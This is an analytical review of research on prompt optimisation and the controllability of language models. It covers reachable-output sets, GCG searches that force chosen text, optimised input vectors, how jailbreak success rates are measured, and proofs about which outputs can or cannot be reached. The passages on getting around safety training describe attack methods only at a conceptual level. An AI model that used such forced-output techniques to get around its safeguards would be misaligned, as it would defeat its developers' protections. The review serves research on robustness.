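*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) measures how interpretable a latent is without using a written explanation. A judge sees several texts that activate the latent, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and one intruder that does not activate it. If the judge can spot the intruder, the other texts have something recognisable in common. Because each trial uses only one tenth of the range, the researchers can report separate scores for weak, moderate and strong activations.

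*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same test to a model that predicts the structure of molecules such as proteins. Each trial had four genuine examples and one intruder, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With six trials for each populated tenth of each latent's range, 61 of the 141 latents scored significantly above chance. The researchers had chosen latents of low to moderate frequency because, in an earlier comparison, almost none of the frequently active ones had a clear meaning. The test therefore largely left out the latents most often active on ordinary inputs, and sampling the whole range of each latent does not correct for that omission.

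## Prompts optimised to produce chosen outputs

A prompt search can also target the text a model writes, instead of a unit inside the model. The objective is then to maximise the probability of a chosen output, and the search succeeds when the model produces it. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) described such searches in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired state.

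### The reachable set

Their set-up has a fixed text $x_0$ and a prompt $u$, which the researcher chooses and places in front of it. The model reads both and continues by greedy decoding. An output $y$ is reachable from $x_0$ if at least one prompt makes the model continue with $y$. The reachable set contains all such outputs. If prompts may have at most $k$ tokens, it is

$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k,\ \text{the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}$$

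Saying that $y$ belongs to this set is an existence claim, so one working prompt proves it. The outputs a search finds are therefore only a lower bound on the set, as the review *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes.

A model would be fully controllable if every possible output were reachable from every starting text. Nobody can test that directly, so Bhargava and colleagues defined a statistical version. Let $D$ be a dataset of pairs, each with a starting text and a target output. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable with respect to $D$ if

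$$P_{(x_0, y) \sim D}\left[\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\right] \le \epsilon$$

For example, if prompts of at most 10 tokens can produce the target in 97 per cent of pairs, the model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$.

This claim is about the fraction of targets that at least one prompt can produce. A target counts the same whether one prompt in ten produces it or one in $10^{40}$, so even a model with $\epsilon = 0$ might almost never produce most of these outputs in ordinary use.

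### Three choices of target

Bhargava and colleagues tested three language models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. Each starting text was a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, and each target was a single token. For prompts of up to three tokens, they built the prompt backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. For prompts of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, they used GCG, the token-swapping search described above.

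The researchers chose the targets in three ways. The table gives the percentage of targets that the search reached with at most 10 tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| Each of the 75 tokens the model thought likeliest | 89.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| A token sampled evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46.4 | not tested | not tested |

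The true next token is an easy target because models are trained to predict the next token of similar text. Many of the targets were probably at or near the top of the ranking before the search began. The figures for the two smaller models come from 5,000 pairs each, and the figure for Falcon-40b comes from 500.

The 75 most likely tokens are a harder test but still a narrow one, because they make up about 0.1 per cent of Falcon's 65,536-token vocabulary. The 1,875 pairs for each smaller model also came from only 25 starting texts, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

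The third test used 616 pairs. A random sample of that size contains, on average, less than one token from the top 75, so the test covers vocabulary that the second test left out almost entirely. The search reached 286 of the 616 targets.

All three results are correct for their own dataset. The first is the relevant one for whether a short prompt can restore the right continuation of an encyclopaedia article. The relevant figure for whether a prompt can force an arbitrary word is 46 per cent, which the paper's abstract leaves out. The abstract does mention that short prompts can turn some of the least likely tokens into the most likely ones. This is a true existence claim about some tokens, but a reader who sees it next to "97%" and "85%" could easily take it for a general rule.

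### Why a low probability is a weak safeguard

Among the 286 evenly sampled targets that the search reached, a token's original rank was almost unrelated to the length of prompt it needed. Some tokens from the bottom of the ranking ranked first after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. In the other two tests, original probability was also a poor predictor of prompt length, except that tokens that were already probable never needed a long prompt. Improbable tokens sometimes needed a long prompt and sometimes a short one.

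The original rank describes the model's response to $x_0$ alone, and adding earlier text can change it. After the word "Barack", a language model nearly always continues with "Obama". But if the earlier text has opened a square bracket just before the name, the most likely continuation may be a closing bracket. The closing bracket ranks low after "Barack" alone because such contexts are rare, but anyone who controls the earlier text can supply one.

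A model that sees $x_0$ without its context has to average over the contexts it might have come from. For an ideal predictor,

$$P(y \mid x_0) = \sum_u P(u \mid x_0)\, P(y \mid u, x_0)$$

An output $y$ with an average probability of one in a million can have that probability in every context, or it can be certain in one context out of every million and impossible in the rest. Ordinary text would contain $y$ equally often in both cases, but a prompt search could make $y$ more likely only in the second.

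A developer who finds that a model gives an unwanted word a tiny probability on ordinary text still knows little about whether a chosen prompt could produce that word. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that measures based on prior probability cannot guarantee that an output is outside the reachable set.

A token's rank helps to predict whether a short search will succeed. On Falcon-7b, the search reached 89 per cent of the top 75 tokens but only 46 per cent of tokens in general. The flat relation between rank and prompt length covers only the targets that the search reached. If low-ranked tokens more often need prompts longer than 10 tokens, the search's 10-token limit would have excluded the cases that could show it.

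### From one token to a sentence

The one-token experiments do not show that prompts can make a model produce almost any output, a common impression of this research expressed in the title of *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024). Falcon has 65,536 possible one-token outputs and about $10^{96}$ possible twenty-token outputs. To produce a chosen sentence, a single prompt has to make each token the most likely choice in turn, while the model responds increasingly to what it has already written.

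In one harmless test in that paper, a prompt of 256 optimised tokens made a model write a chosen 15-digit number. Longer targets needed longer prompts, and the researchers say the prompt may have to grow faster than the target. If so, the model's maximum input length would limit how much text anyone could force it to write.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran GCG on chat models with whole sentences as targets. They allowed 20 prompt tokens and counted a success when the model's answer contained the exact target text. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the search succeeded for 40 per cent of opening sentences from Wikipedia, 29 per cent of news headlines and 20 per cent of opening sentences from company emails. On Vicuna, a chat model built on an earlier Llama, the figures were 66, 40 and 35 per cent.

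Success fell sharply as targets got longer. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 71 per cent on Llama 2 and 91 per cent on Vicuna. For targets longer than 22 tokens, it was below 10 per cent on Llama 2 and below 20 per cent on Vicuna. Allowing 30 prompt tokens instead of 20 raised the success rate for Wikipedia text on Llama 2 from 40 to 67 per cent, so the limit on prompt length caused some of the failures. The content of the target also mattered, since the search succeeded for fewer than 3 per cent of random token strings.

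Researchers have also used optimised prompts to draw longer unintended outputs from chat models trained for safety.

A user can often get a chat model to produce a chosen sentence without any search, by asking the model to repeat it. Cherepanova and Zou found that on Vicuna, this plain request made ordinary target sentences more probable than optimised prompts did, while on Llama 2 the optimised prompts did better. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write readable prompts that would make another, Llama-3.1 8B, produce a given string. In some training runs, the prompt-writing model mostly learned to ask for repetition. When the researchers penalised strategies from earlier rounds, it found others, such as writing the beginning of a passage that Llama would naturally complete with the string.

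The claim that a prompt can make a model produce "almost anything" may therefore be nearly true for short sentences, but partly because the model can copy text from the prompt. The claim is interesting only if the prompt is restricted, for example if it must be shorter than the output or must not contain it. A limit of 10 tokens is such a restriction when the target is a paragraph, but not when the target is one token, since the prompt can include that token.

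Models can fail even to copy a string if it is too long. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) trained several models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. The models copied short strings almost perfectly, but accuracy fell abruptly beyond a certain length, which differed between models.

The longest outputs in recent experiments come from optimised vectors, which replace token embeddings and need not match any real token. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), 16 such vectors were enough to make Llama-3.2-1B reproduce a text of 7,168 tokens. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that vectors optimised for the same text from different random starts often end up far apart, so quite different inputs can produce the same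 text.

Meyer and colleagues ran the same kind of test on small models from four families, Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. They used between one and five vectors, and tested 20 target texts for each combination of vector count and target length. For a given number of vectors, the search nearly always succeeded up to a certain target length, beyond which the success rate dropped sharply. The length at which half the targets failed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The search succeeded on longer targets when they were passages from books than when they were random strings, probably because the model can predict much of a natural passage and the vectors need to supply only the rest.

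These results prove that a model's later layers can produce very long chosen texts from a tiny input, but not that anyone could type a prompt with the same effect. Vectors may allow far more control than typed prompts, since a token selects one item from a vocabulary, while a vector can hold thousands of separately adjustable numbers. BERT's neurons, for example, responded far more strongly to arbitrary mixtures of words than to real words. *GenCtrl* (2026), which used more ordinary inputs and estimated reachable sets by sampling, found that current language and image models were seldom controllable on simple tasks.

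### The targets that searches miss

The search on Falcon-7b failed for 330 of the 616 evenly sampled tokens, but those 330 may still be reachable. At each prompt length above three, GCG ran for 34 rounds of 768 candidates, or about 26,000 prompts, whereas there are about $10^{48}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. Cherepanova and Zou ran the same method for 1,000 rounds.

A higher limit on prompt length might also have helped. In the tests with true next tokens, the share of targets that the search missed fell roughly exponentially as the maximum prompt length grew from 1 to 10 tokens. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether that trend continues. If it did, and if it also applied to the evenly sampled tokens, longer prompts would reach many of the 330.

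Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often such searches miss a prompt that exists. They used GPT-2, a model small enough for brute force. They took openings of text from Wikipedia, placed up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded how the model continued. They chose as targets continuations that appeared about once in a million trials, so they knew that some prompt of the permitted length produced each target.

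The researchers then gave the same targets to two of the leading prompt optimisers of the time and accepted any prompt that worked. With prompts the same length in tokens as the known solution, the better optimiser succeeded in 11 per cent of cases and the other in 3 per cent. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 31 and 10 per cent.

Brute force scored 100 per cent on this test only because the targets came from its own search. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it is a poor way to reach a target chosen in advance. The experiment does prove that when the optimisers failed, a working prompt existed and their search missed it.

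We can put a rough number on how little such a failure means. Suppose that a working prompt is as likely as not to exist, and that the search finds one 11 per cent of the time when it does. A failed search then lowers the probability that a prompt exists from 50 per cent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.89}{0.5 \times 0.89 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47 \text{ per cent}$$

The same optimisers had also mostly failed to get unwanted text from Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues did not conclude from this that training had made Vicuna robust, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. GCG, which appeared the following month, did get unwanted text from Vicuna.

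Nobody has published how often the Falcon search succeeds on tokens known to be reachable, so its 54 per cent failure rate is hard to interpret. One could estimate this by running the model on random ten-token prompts, recording the tokens it produces, and running the search on those tokens. If the search recovered nearly all of them, its failures on other tokens would be fair evidence that many tokens are unreachable. Li and colleagues collected data of this kind for another purpose. They ran a model on ordinary prompts, recorded its answers, and trained a second model to work back from answer to prompt, so every answer in that training set had a known prompt.

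To show that an output is unreachable, a demonstration has to cover every input. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) does this for single tokens. A model's last layer scores each token by combining a list of features with that token's list of weights. If one token's weights are exactly the average of two other tokens' weights, its score is always the average of their scores. It can never score higher than both, so no prompt can make it the highest-scoring token.

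Grivas and colleagues checked 150 public models for this and more general arrangements, using algorithms that don't search for prompts. They found such tokens in 13 of the models, and very few in each. Tokens this rare are unlikely to explain why a search missed more than half of Falcon's vocabulary.

Some recent work still concludes too much from a failed search. In *Spurious Prompts* (2026), a generator produced readable and gibberish prompts unrelated to the task. The gibberish changed models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions at least as much as the readable prompts did, but it failed to make the models always choose option A. The paper concludes that steering a model to such a specific output "strictly requires" a coherent text. The experiment shows only that this generator did not find gibberish that worked. Cherepanova and Zou had already found gibberish that made other models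 write whole sentences exactly, though fixing one answer across many questions is a different task and may well be harder.

### Working once and working every time

A prompt can succeed once without being reliable. The definition of reachability allows for this because it assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose a prompt gives each of the 20 tokens in a target sentence a probability of 0.8. Greedy decoding then produces the sentence on every run. If the model samples its tokens instead, as chat services often do, the sentence appears with a probability of $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 per cent.

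Meyer and colleagues point out that if no prompt produces a text under greedy decoding, no prompt can give it a probability above one half under random sampling. Each token in a text with a probability above one half must also have a probability above one half, so greedy decoding would choose every token.

Removing or replacing a single token stopped more than 70 per cent of Cherepanova and Zou's prompts from working, and changing two or more stopped over 90 per cent. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and of nouns that are rare in the training data, and that a small subset of a model's activations is enough to tell them apart from natural text. A user is therefore very unlikely to type one by accident, but some other prompts that produce the same output may be ordinary text.

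Published success rates often combine many attempts, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^K$, and the chance of succeeding every time is $p^K$. For ten attempts this gives:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
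|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98 per cent chance in 400. All three figures describe the same model and prompt. The paper also warns against applying this calculation to an average success rate across requests. Suppose one request never succeeds and another succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Their average is 1 per cent, so the calculation gives a 98 per cent success rate over 400 attempts. The true rate is about 50 per cent, because the second request almost certainly succeeds at least once and the first never does.

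The chance of at least one success across repeated attempts is the right measure of whether a determined person could obtain an output even once. It is a poor guide to what happens when somebody uses the prompt a single time, and a worse guide to whether the prompt works reliably.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how dependably prompts can circumvent the safety training of chat models. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The usual practice is to ask the judge once, but the researchers asked it up to ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". According to their summary, this lowered measured success by up to 30 percentage points. In their main comparison of eleven combinations of method, model and judge, the fall was between 12 and 24 points, and the methods' ranking did not change.

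Monteuuis and colleagues traced the fall in success rate entirely to randomness in the judge, so it does not show that the prompts often fail when someone tries them again. When the researchers removed that randomness, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one.

A variation on one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose that seven answers out of ten are clearly harmful and three are borderline, and that the judge calls a borderline answer harmful half the time. One verdict per answer gives an average success rate of 85 per cent. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten gives 70 per cent, because a borderline answer passes about once in a thousand times. The rate drops by 15 points although the prompts and answers are the same. The stricter rule can also miss clearly harmful answers. If the judge overlooked such an answer 2 per cent of the time,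 the answer would fail the ten-verdict test about 18 per cent of the time.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers ran the model on each candidate prompt up to ten times with different random seeds, and kept the prompt only if the judge classified every answer as harmful. Compared with keeping prompts after one success, this raised the success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 percentage points. A collection of prompts that have each worked once therefore seems to mix prompts that work reliably with prompts that succeeded by chance. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evaluation set contained only ten requests, so a single changed result could move a rate by ten percentage points.

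## Proofs about maxima and reachable outputs

Unlike a search, which tests only some of a network's possible inputs, a proof can cover all of them, but only for networks that meet its assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's highest and lowest activations guarantee almost nothing about the activations in between. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can output any vector if its input vectors can be chosen freely. Typed prompts can produce far fewer outputs, and for short prompts a simple count shows how few.

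### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues assume that the researcher knows more than any real search could tell her. She knows exactly which input $x_{\max}$ activates the unit most, which input $x_{\min}$ activates it least, and the two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. She must then predict the activation on every other input. She may use any rule, and the rule's score is its largest error on any input. Inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and activations also lie between 0 and 1.

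One rule is to guess the midpoint $m$ every time. If $r$ is the unit's range, the gap between its highest and lowest activations, this guess is never wrong by more than half of $r$:

$$|f(x) - m| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,r$$

This rule ignores $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, so it works equally well for someone who has never seen the optimised image. The theorem shows that no rule has a better guarantee, even if it uses the image. For any rule and any unit, some other function has the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs, and the rule's error on that function is at least half the range for some input.

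Two functions of a single number show why:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\ 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\ 2x)$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, $f_1$ is flat as far as the middle and then climbs, while $f_2$ climbs first and is then flat. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$. A researcher who knows only this must make the same prediction for both functions at $x = 0.5$, where one gives 0 and the other gives 1, so she will be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them. She can't even tell whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is the subject of a second theorem. (The flat stretches mean that each function reaches one of its extremes at many points. Tilting them very slightly would remove the ties and barely change the errors.)

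These two functions differ at almost every input, so confusing them would matter in practice. If inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, $f_1$ reaches 0.9 or more on 5 per cent of them and $f_2$ on 55 per cent. Steeper slopes could bring those figures as close to 0 and 100 per cent as we like. A function's extremes therefore put almost no limit on how often it responds strongly.

### Which assumptions help

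The theorem holds for functions with no restrictions, and also for three narrower classes: neural networks, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. The two functions above belong to all of these classes, and a network with one or two units can compute either.

It even holds for networks trained to minimise their average error. For each of the two functions, Geirhos and colleagues describe training data for which that function is the best possible fit. But they can choose any data, so "trained" is a much weaker condition here than "trained on millions of photographs".

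For convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, they proved a weaker bound of a quarter of the range. Their example compares a straight line with a function that is flat until halfway and then climbs. The true bound is larger than a quarter, because moving the bend closer to the end brings the error as close to half the range as we like.

Constant functions are an exception, since their maximum and minimum are equal. So are affine functions of one number, because two points determine a straight line. (An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.) With two or more inputs, the extremes are no longer enough. Suppose that one number measures how much bird a picture contains and another how much branch. Consider two units:

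$$0.9 \times \text{bird} + 0.1 \times \text{branch} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times \text{bird} + 0.9 \times \text{branch}$$

Both units respond most to a picture with a bird and a branch, and least to a picture with neither. A bird without a branch gives 0.9 on the first unit and 0.1 on the second. The optimised image is the same for both, although the first is close to a bird detector and the second to a branch detector.

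Constraining the search would help in this case. If the search kept the norm of the picture fixed, it would return mostly bird for the first unit and mostly branch for the second, just as Erhan and colleagues recovered the weights of a first-layer unit. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make affine functions predictable, but this does not extend to units in higher layers, because they are not affine.

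The last exception is a function that is known to change slowly. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast it can change: moving the input by some distance changes the activation by at most $L$ times that distance. The half-range bound still applies whenever

$$2\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) \le L\,|x_{\max} - x_{\min}|$$

which means that the function could climb from its minimum to its maximum in half the distance between them. In the example, both functions have a slope of 2 where they climb, so a researcher who knows only that $L$ is 2 gains nothing. If she knows that $L$ is 1.5, the activation at $x = 0.5$ must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and her best rule is never wrong by more than 0.25. If $L$ is 1, only a straight line fits and she can predict everything. Ordinary image classifiers are nowhere near this smooth, since tiny deliberate changes to a picture can swing their scores across most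 of the range.

### Whether trained units are kinder than the theorem

One objection is that these results describe the worst case. They show that the researcher would be wrong about some function with the same extremes, but training may rarely produce that function.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that they cannot say how often their counterexamples arise in trained networks. They write that finding out would mean knowing which networks training on realistic data tends to produce, which would require solving some very large open problems in learning theory. They defend the counterexamples as simple functions that training could easily learn, and note that there are whole families of them. Their fooling circuit is a counterexample inside a real classifier, but they built it by hand.

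Experiments with people seem to contradict the second theorem. In a study by Borowski and colleagues, participants with only synthesised images as a guide picked the more activating of two photographs 82 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues reply that how a person interprets the images can happen to suit the units in the test. Anyone who does better than chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others with the same extremes, and nobody can currently tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

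The first part of that reply is correct, but the second part depends on counting all the functions in a class equally, and training does not sample them evenly. Participants scored about as well on random channels as on channels chosen for their clear images, so units that suit human readers can't be rare in that network. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but experiments can still provide good evidence. That evidence is strong only for photographs from the very top and bottom of a unit's range. For slightly less extreme photographs, participants shown synthesised images scored close to chance, which is consistent with a pessimistic reading of the theorem.

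### Some input for every output vector

Jiang and Haghtalab asked whether training can make an output impossible. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. If a language model were surjective, no amount of safety training could remove every input that produces a given harmful text.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which takes in a vector for every token and puts out another. The proof relies on two common features of these blocks. A skip connection adds the block's input to whatever the block computes, so the block changes the vector instead of replacing it. Pre-layer normalisation rescales the vector before the computation starts. Together they give

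$$g(x) = x + h(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation and $h$ is the rest of the block, which can be any continuous function. The normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, brings the vector to a standard length, and applies a learned scale and shift. However long $x$ is, $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ therefore stays within a ball of fixed size. A continuous function cannot grow without limit inside such a ball, so there is some number $M$ that the length of $h(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds. In other words, the block moves every vector by at most $M$.

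In one dimension with $M = 5$, for example, an input of −1,000 gives an output of at most −995, and an input of 1,000 gives at least 995. The output changes continuously in between, so it passes through every value from −995 to 995. The same argument with inputs further from zero covers any other value.

For longer vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous function from a solid ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

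1. Choose any target vector $y$. We need an $x$ for which $x + h(\mathrm{LN}(x)) = y$.
2. Rearrange this as $x = y - h(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ and call the right-hand side $F(x)$. We now need a point that $F$ leaves where it was.
3. The length of $F(x)$ is never more than $\|y\| + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\|y\| + M + 1$ into itself.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, $F$ has a fixed point $x^*$ in that ball, and $g(x^*) = y$.

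The argument also works for whole sequences of vectors and for a stack of blocks. For a stack, one can find the input that makes the last block produce the target output, then the input that makes the previous block produce that input, and so on back to the first block. The argument holds for any weights, so it applies before training, after training and after any further safety training that keeps the same architecture.

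Jiang and Haghtalab found that without the skip connection, neither standard attention nor a simple two-layer network is reliably surjective. For instance, some two-layer networks sum non-negative numbers using only positive weights and then add a constant, so no input can bring the result below that constant.

The same reasoning applies to some image generators and robot controllers. An image generator that turns random noise into a picture through fixed steps can produce almost any picture from some noise pattern, but it may practically never draw that pattern. Certain robot controllers can likewise produce almost any sequence of actions, given the right sequence of input vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of playing the robot a video clip, but the theorem does not prove that a camera could ever produce the necessary vectors.

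### The newspaper sentence

To test the theory, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, output 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025. The sentences were up to 37 words long and cannot have been in GPT-2's training data. The researchers also tried 25 strings of random words, with lengths from 2 to 50.

The program used gradient descent to find the input one position at a time. It started from a vector of zeros and took 200 steps to bring the model's output at the first position close to the vector for the first wanted token. It then fixed that input and moved on to the second position. The search succeeded for all 45 texts and took about ten seconds per token.

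To produce these sentences, the researchers gave GPT-2 a new vector of hundreds of adjustable numbers at each position and read one output there, instead of having it add one token after another to a prompt as usual. The input therefore contained everything needed to specify the sentence.

Jiang and Haghtalab point out that even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective. Anyone can make it output a newspaper article by entering the article. Surjectivity is therefore not evidence of what a model has learned or stored. The GPT-2 result is an existence proof that a model can output a text that was not in its training data. This matters in copyright cases, where people treat a model's output of a text as evidence of copying.

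The proof also gives no method for finding the input, because Brouwer's theorem only guarantees that a fixed point exists. The ball that contains it grows with the length of the target vector. The search on GPT-2 was easy, but that is an experimental result about one small model.

Jiang and Haghtalab treat surjectivity as further evidence that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. The conclusion is reasonable, but their theorem adds little support for it. People who can feed a model arbitrary vectors usually have its weights and could retrain it instead. They would also need to know the text they wanted in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab note that someone could get round this second limit by forcing only the opening words of an answer, after which the model might continue with information that the person did not have.

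### From vectors to tokens

A user who types a prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens. There are finitely many prompts of any given length, so they produce finitely many output vectors, and almost every vector is unreachable.

Prompts can miss nearly all possible internal vectors even if each prompt produces a different one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a typical transformer, two different prompts practically never lead to exactly the same internal vector at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no duplicates.

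A model that cannot reach most vectors may still reach most tokens, because a huge range of vectors decodes to the same token. Grivas and colleagues found that some models have a few tokens that can never score highest. These tokens tend to be rare in text.

Ordinary generation also breaks the proof. Suppose that a model's first output vector $b_1$ becomes its next input. Each block moves a vector by a limited amount, so the whole stack moves it by at most some number $C$, and the second output must satisfy

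$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C$$

No prompt can make two successive outputs differ by more than this bound. Jiang and Haghtalab call the result arguably reassuring, but it does not rule out any particular sentence. Real models feed back the vector for the chosen token rather than the raw output, and vectors close together can decode to different tokens.

Freely chosen vectors can still control a lot of ordinary generation. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised a single input vector to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a passage from a book. They started with the first token and added the next one each time the model reproduced everything so far. On average they reached 1,438 tokens, with every token correct under greedy decoding.

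Earlier work, including *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used an easier test called teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier tokens at every step and predicts only the next one. Tarasov and colleagues found that vectors with 99 per cent accuracy on this test could score below 1 per cent when the model had to continue from its own output. The errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens, and one wrong token at the start makes the rest of the text diverge from the target. An existence claim about generated text therefore has to be tested by having the model generate the text itself.

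The average of 1,438 tokens is a lower bound on what one vector can do. When Tarasov and colleagues changed how the search moved through the space of vectors, the average rose to 1,697. The same change raised the average for SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, from 335 to 957, which means that the search had caused much of that model's apparent limit.

### Counting prompts

For typed prompts, a simple count gives a limit that no search can beat. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, uses greedy decoding, and always starts from the same fixed text. Each prompt then leads to exactly one output. The number of outputs cannot exceed the number of prompts, so prompts of up to $k$ tokens reach at most this share of all $n$-token outputs:

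$$\frac{1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^k}{V^n} \approx V^{\,k-n}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of up to 10 tokens and about $10^{94}$ outputs of 20 tokens, so at most about one output in $10^{47}$ is reachable by these prompts. The bound does not depend on how the model works or how well it was trained.

If the model samples its tokens at random instead, every text has some tiny probability after every prompt, so we have to ask which texts a prompt makes reasonably likely. For any one prompt, at most a million outputs can each have a probability of one in a million or more. Even with that low threshold, the 10-token prompts cover at most about one 20-token output in $10^{41}$.

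The counting argument is consistent with the experiments on single tokens by Bhargava and colleagues. There are far more short prompts than tokens in Falcon's vocabulary, so counting alone does not rule out that every one-token output is reachable.

It also does not show that short prompts miss the texts people care about. Nearly all of the $10^{94}$ outputs are random strings of tokens. We can estimate how many are ordinary text by measuring information in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Ten tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry about 156 bits. The cross-entropy that Thompson and colleagues reported for short stretches of the Pile works out to a little over 5 bits per token, so 20 tokens of ordinary text take about 107 bits. There are therefore more than enough 10-token prompts to give every plausible 20-token passage its own.

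Ten typed tokens can supply at most 156 bits, which is enough to specify about 30 tokens of text at 5 bits per token. In the experiment by Tarasov and colleagues, where the model could use hundreds of earlier tokens to predict the next, book text took only about 3 bits per token. At that rate, 156 bits would be enough for about 50 tokens. Most ordinary texts much longer than this have no 10-token prompt that produces them from a given start. The single optimised vector in that experiment supplied about 4,400 bits, roughly 28 times as much as ten typed tokens can.

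Cherepanova and Zou's searches mostly failed on targets longer than 22 tokens. By the same rough estimate, their 20 prompt tokens could carry enough information to specify more than 50 tokens of ordinary text, so most of those failures need an explanation other than the prompt's limited capacity. The searches may have missed working prompts, or the model may respond to many different prompts with the same few texts.

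### A limit on one layer of attention

Counting arguments treat the model as a black box. Bhargava and colleagues instead used the model's structure to prove a limit on self-attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position, self-attention computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens that position can draw on. In their set-up, the input consists of a fixed text and a prompt of $k$ tokens that the researcher controls.

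The output at a given position is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and a contribution from the prompt. Suppose the researcher wants the output to point in a certain direction, but the fixed text's contribution points partly sideways. The prompt has to cancel the sideways part, but its own contribution is limited in size, because each of its vectors has a limited length and can receive only a limited share of the weight in the average. If the sideways part is too large, no prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the wanted output.

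In symbols, the wanted output is unreachable if, at any position $i$ in the fixed text,

$$\left\| Y^{\,i}_{x,\perp} \right\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u$$

The left-hand side is the size of the sideways part when the layer's input is the fixed text alone. On the right, $M_u$ is the maximum length of a prompt vector, and $\sigma_v$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector before averaging. The fraction compares $e^{\alpha}$, an upper bound on the weight one prompt token can receive, with $g_i$, the total weight of the fixed tokens.

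The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts can overcome a stronger pull. If the factors multiplying $k$ come to 0.5 and the sideways part has a length of 3, no prompt of up to five tokens can produce the output. At six tokens, the theorem no longer rules out the output, but a suitable prompt may still not exist.

This result proves that an output is impossible, which no number of failed searches could do, but it covers a small part of a language model. It applies to a single attention layer, without the skip connection that makes a complete block surjective when someone controls every input vector. A full model has many such layers with other computations between them. The theorem also excludes one exact output vector at a time, so proving a token unreachable would require ruling out every vector that decodes to it.

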